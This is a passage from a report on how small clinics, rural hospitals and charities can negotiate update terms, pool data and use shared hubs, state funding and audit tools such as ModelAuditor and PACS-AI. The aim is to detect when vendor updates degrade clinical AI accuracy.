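No survey seems to have measured how often small organizations obtain such terms, but people who work with these organizations are pessimistic. Mark Sendak co-leads the Health AI Partnership, a Duke University-based collaboration that helps health organizations adopt AI. He told Fierce Healthcare that small organizations lack "the purchasing power, the leverage of a Duke or a Mayo". He also said that some EHRs restrict which outside AI tools a clinic can connect, leaving it fewer vendors to negotiate with. Jordan Everson of Georgetown University told Zionts and Tahir that rural organizations run a fairly high risk of signing contracts they come to regret.

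A small buyer is more likely to win concessions if it first asks for terms that cost the vendor little. A vendor writes one update notice and one change log for all its customers, so it saves almost nothing by refusing them to a two-doctor practice. Pinning and rollback cost more because the vendor has to keep two versions running. A clinic that can't get them should at least insist on notice and the right to cancel.

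Group purchasing is the main remedy for weak bargaining power. A clinic that would spend $5,000 a year on a tool matters little to the vendor, but 40 such clinics can together offer a contract worth $200,000 a year and share one lawyer. The group's managers may not always share the clinics' interests. Many American health care purchasing groups earn fees from vendors based on members' purchases, so a clinic should ask whether its group would lose money by rejecting a product.

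Many American school districts use a standard privacy agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium. It includes an optional page where the vendor offers the same terms to other districts in the state, so a small district can sign that page and get what a larger one negotiated. The agreement protects students' data and doesn't address whether a chatbot's answers get worse, but the same arrangement could work for notice and rollback.

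Some of the free advice for small buyers comes from groups with ties to vendors. The National Rural Health Association announced a toolkit for fall 2026 with questions for hospitals to ask vendors (NRHA, 2026). It is writing the toolkit with Viz.ai, which sells AI for coordinating care and has little reason to include the questions it would find hardest to answer. The American Hospital Association's guidance for rural hospitals, which Microsoft sponsored, makes sensible recommendations: testing vendors' claims, running a pilot before wider use and revalidating every AI tool once a year.

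### What pooled cases can reveal

A hospital with 50 septic patients a year needs about 16 months to collect the 67 cases that would show a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 45%. If twenty such hospitals pool their cases, they have 1,000 a year and need about 24 days. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% requires about 600 cases, which the group would collect in seven months and a single hospital in 12 years.

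Each month, a nurse at each of the 20 hospitals could report the model version, the alert threshold, the number of septic patients, and how many of them the tool flagged before treatment began. This reporting doesn't require a shared database of patient records. The hospitals need to define sepsis and count cases in the same way. They should group the results by model version instead of by date, because some hospitals may install an update months after others.

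Pooling works well when the same fault affects every hospital, but it can hide a fault at one hospital. Suppose the vendor fine-tunes its model separately for each site, and the update leaves sensitivity at 60% in 19 hospitals but cuts it to 20% in the twentieth. The pooled figure falls only to (19 × 60% + 20%)/20, or 58%. Detecting a drop that small would take about 3,700 cases, or nearly four years, by the same method as before. In that time, the tool would miss about 75 more septic patients at the twentieth hospital than at the old sensitivity.

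The group therefore has to look at each hospital's results as well as the total. It could investigate any hospital where the tool caught five or fewer of the first 20 septic patients after the update. A tool with a sensitivity of 60% would catch so few only 0.16% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm at one or more of the 20 hospitals is about 3%. At the hospital where the tool is faulty, the rule would detect the fault about 80% of the time, after the five months or so it would take to see 20 cases.

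Pooling barely helps with a moderate fault at one site, such as a drop from 60% to 45%, because data from the other 19 hospitals' patients provide little evidence about a model fitted to different data. Comparing sites can still help the hospital decide where to look, for instance if it is the only one whose alerts fell by half after an update.

The hospitals could learn more by staggering their updates. If ten install an update while ten keep the old version, each group would collect the 136 cases needed for a comparison in about 14 weeks. The hospitals should choose at random which ones update first, because otherwise the larger and better-staffed ones might volunteer and make the new version look better. Even then, differences between hospitals could obscure the result. A 90-day pin would be slightly too short for this comparison, so the hospitals would want a four-month pin.

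Charities can pool test questions in a similar way. Twenty housing charities that use the same assistant could each write 15 questions and rerun them after an update, which takes each charity about half an hour. The combined 300 questions would probably reveal a fault that affects 1% of answers, which one charity's set of 50 would probably miss. This works only if the charities use the same model, instructions and documents, and each should still test local rules itself.

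### Networks that help small sites

The Health AI Partnership has the most developed plan for helping small health organizations. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regional and specialist hubs that would help smaller organizations choose tools, test them on local patients and monitor them afterwards. Several hubs could serve the same hospital. For example, a community hospital with a sepsis tool might get help from a medical center that already uses one and from a law firm that knows the rules.

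They support the plan with two precedents. From 2010, federally funded centers helped small practices adopt electronic health records (EHRs), and by 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of an EHR, compared with 58% of other practices. Similar centers later supported telehealth, and the share of physicians whose practices offered it rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. But practices that joined the EHR program may already have been more interested in EHRs, and the pandemic explains much of the growth in telehealth. Both sets of figures measure adoption, so they don't show that a regional center can detect a faulty update.

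Gulamali and colleagues also argue that regulators should build this support before requiring local validation, because organizations that can't do the testing would otherwise have to go without AI. Some could well lose useful tools that way. But going without an untested tool is sometimes safer, so the argument is stronger for tools with good evidence from elsewhere.

Practical experience is limited so far. The partnership chose five organizations for a 12-month program, in a country with about 1,600 community health centers and more than 6,000 hospitals. Participants got help from Duke's staff, monthly office hours with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper, and mentoring from Kaiser Permanente. North Country used the program to prepare a pilot of software that drafts doctors' notes, but its clinics had internet problems almost daily, and its chief information officer and compliance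 director both left. The pilot had not begun when Fierce Healthcare described it, so we can learn more from it about the difficulty of getting started than about monitoring updates.

The partnership also helps run free monthly webinars for clinics that serve poorer patients, which were still running in August 2026 (Center for Care Innovations, *AI in Action*, 2026). A webinar can reach many more clinics than a mentoring program, but nobody checks a particular clinic's alerts during it.

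Community health centers may get more direct help from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The coalition and the centers' national association plan a certification program for vendors that want to sell to the centers. The coalition also wants its network of testing organizations to validate models for these settings, Fierce Healthcare reports. Such help might matter because ongoing oversight takes staff and money, and more than 60% of health centers in one survey found even the cost of maintaining a telehealth platform challenging, according to Healthcare Dive.

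A small clinic can also get its software through an organization large enough to employ specialists. *AI in Safety Net Facilities* (Stoll, 2025) reports that OCHIN, a nonprofit, supplies technology to more than 300 independent organizations. They include a third of the country's federally qualified health centers, which serve patients who have trouble paying for care. OCHIN could monitor a model across many clinics that each have too few cases to do so alone. But it also chooses and supplies the software, so its members should ask to see unfavorable results too.

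### Registries, accreditation and vendors' own monitoring

Other programs provide guidance, pooled data or software. The table shows who pays for them and whether small sites can realistically take part.

| Program | What it does | Who pays | Independence from vendors | Small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry | Compares AI results with radiologists' reports and with other sites | Mainly participating imaging facilities | Run by a professional society | Can join if they can connect their imaging systems |
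| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Recommends local oversight, including continued monitoring and confidential reports of safety problems | The guidance is free, but hospitals supply the staff | The coalition has vendor members | Can use it, but have to do the monitoring themselves |
| URAC's AI accreditation | Reviews how an organization governs AI | The organization seeking accreditation | Separate from the vendor, but paid by the applicant | Cost and paperwork may deter them |
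| Epic's free monitoring software | Calculates a model's accuracy from a hospital's data | Epic supplies the code and the hospital supplies the staff | Written by a vendor, though outsiders can inspect the code | Need someone who can run Python programs |

The registry is the closest of these to pooled monitoring, since it collects results from many sites over time. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake in the report, and the registry would then count this as agreement. The registry also covers only imaging, so it can't help monitor a sepsis score or a chatbot.

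Guidance and accreditation mostly concern an organization's procedures. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) presents URAC's program as a test of whether an organization governs AI responsibly. A vendor with good procedures is probably more likely to catch a bad update. But accreditation doesn't show that a version released eight months later works at a particular clinic.

Vendor software can save a hospital a lot of work, but the hospital still has to make sure the software leaves out scores from after treatment began. None of the programs in the table appears to have published how many bad updates it caught at small sites.

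### Whether the rural health fund pays for evaluation

American states could pay for shared monitoring with money from the Rural Health Transformation Program, through which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) offers $50 billion over five years. GAO's *Rural Health Transformation Program* reports that states received $10 billion in the first year, with awards ranging from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas.

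The rules allow spending on evaluation but do little to require it. CMS's *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), the notice inviting states to apply, lists training and technical assistance for AI among the permitted uses of funds. CMS also asked states how they would judge whether new technologies suit rural providers, and gave group purchasing as an example of partnership. States had to choose at least four measures for each project, but the examples included counts of new programs launched. According to the notice, "A formal evaluation is not required", although one could strengthen an application. The notice also bars spending on independent research and development, so a state would be safer describing shared monitoring as technical assistance.

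Much of the Rural Health Transformation money will probably go to new technology. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) found that all 50 states had proposed technology projects. GovTech's *Do Alaska Rural Health Transformation Funds Point to AI?* (2026) quotes an Alaska lawmaker who said the program's design "is almost directing us to AI". *States Bet Big on Rural Health Startups, With a Silicon Valley Twist* (Tribble, 2026) reports that a call for new technology in Louisiana drew more than 200 pitches, for $250,000 to $3 million each. Many of the companies winning this money are untested, and their products may change often in the first few years.

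Zionts and Tahir found that several states are using the fund to create groups that will help rural organizations vet, select or monitor AI tools. States differ in what they plan to measure. Connecticut will track how often AI monitoring devices raise accurate alerts, which is roughly their positive predictive value. But many states' applications mention only adoption. Vermont, for instance, asks organizations with AI note-taking software to report how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not whether it saves time. Those figures would stay the same if an update made the notes worse.

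CMS has no reporting rules specific to AI. Under its *Proposed RHTP Reporting Requirements* (2026), states would report on milestones and performance measures, and CMS will use the annual reports to recalculate part of each state's funding. This gives states a reason to meet the targets they set themselves, and a target of "50 clinics using AI" is easier to meet than one for accurate alerts. According to Zionts's *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say* (2026), states don't have to publish their reports, so a clinic in Kansas might never learn that a tool it uses had failed in Nebraska.

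Keeping a shared monitoring team funded is a bigger problem than its annual cost. If a statistician and a nurse who monitored tools for 20 hospitals cost $300,000 a year, that would be about 0.2% of even New Jersey's first award. CMS was due to set the second year's awards by October 31, 2026, but *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026) reports that the agency told states it needed more time. The last budget period ends in October 2030, and vendors will keep updating their tools after that. Before hiring such a team, a state should decide who will pay for it once the awards end.

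States can also use their own programs. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer describes a fund that helps rural health providers vet vendors, manage purchases and set up oversight of their technology. The fund could help a clinic negotiate the terms above, but the clinic would still need someone to read the notices.

### What an automated audit needs

A small site might not need a statistician if software could audit a model cheaply. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program that uses a language model to audit medical AI that reads images. An audit costs less than $0.50 and takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop.

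A user gives ModelAuditor the trained model and a set of images with known answers, then answers questions about how a clinic will use the model, such as which cameras or scanners the clinic has. Two copies of ModelAuditor's language model then debate which measures of accuracy to use and which image changes to simulate, such as dimmer light or blur. ModelAuditor applies these changes to a sample of the images, measures how much accuracy drops, and writes a report with suggested remedies.

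In one test, the researchers told it that rural clinics would use a skin cancer detector on smartphone photos. Modest changes in brightness cut the detector's sensitivity to melanoma from 59% to 47%. The detector also did worse when the spot was off-center or too small in the picture. These warnings seem justified, because the detector's AUROC fell by more than 15% on photos from other hospitals, many of them badly lit or poorly framed.

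The plain-language report was less reliable. It warned that the detector would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but at a sensitivity of 47% the detector would miss more than half. Even at the original 59%, it would miss about four in ten. A clinic that couldn't check the numbers would have relied on the warning and underestimated the danger, so someone who understands sensitivity still needs to read the report.

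Access is a harder problem. A clinic that rents an AI tool doesn't have the trained model, and may not have local images with confirmed diagnoses. It also needs someone who can use a command line. The $0.50 covers only the language model's fees, not the time doctors spend confirming diagnoses. If the audit finds a weakness, the main remedy is to retrain the model on altered images, which only the vendor can do. In the researchers' tests, retraining recovered 15% to 25% of the lost performance.

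ModelAuditor would therefore be more useful to a vendor or a shared hub. Either could use it to audit the old and new versions on the same images before each release, and the contract could require the vendor to pass on the results. It doesn't work for sepsis scores or chatbots. Kuhn and Buettner also acknowledge that no list of simulated changes can be complete, so someone has to keep monitoring the model in use.

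PACS-AI instead gives a hospital its own system for running and monitoring imaging AI. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian sites. The free software records which version of a model produced each result, can test a new model silently before clinicians see its results, and checks incoming images for changes. A drop in accuracy for one group of patients triggers another silent test and, if the problem remains, a rollback.

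At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read heart scans received 607 jobs in about six weeks of 2026 and completed 515. The other 92 failed because the files contained no images of the right type, and the system recorded that reason for each one. Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated 14.9% of the models' reports and approved 78% of those. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the model had missed something important.

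Clinicians were more likely to review results that looked wrong or had been flagged, so that approval rate doesn't measure accuracy. An update could make the unrated reports worse without changing the rate. A small hospital could get a fairer figure by having a doctor check 20 randomly chosen reports each month.

PACS-AI also needs more technical support than a small hospital usually has. Each site must connect it to its own image archive and network and have access to graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it on current patients, while the other four sites mainly analyze old scans. All six are large research or teaching institutions. A regional hub could possibly run the system for several small hospitals, but none of the six sites does this.

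One of its checks would be easy to copy. Kadoury and colleagues found that the same model could give different results at different sites because the supporting software differed. They now ship each model with ten exams and the expected results, so a hospital can confirm that its installation produces those results before anyone relies on it. A small hospital could ask any vendor of imaging AI for ten such exams and rerun them after each update. This would reveal a faulty installation, but not whether the model had become less accurate on the hospital's own patients.
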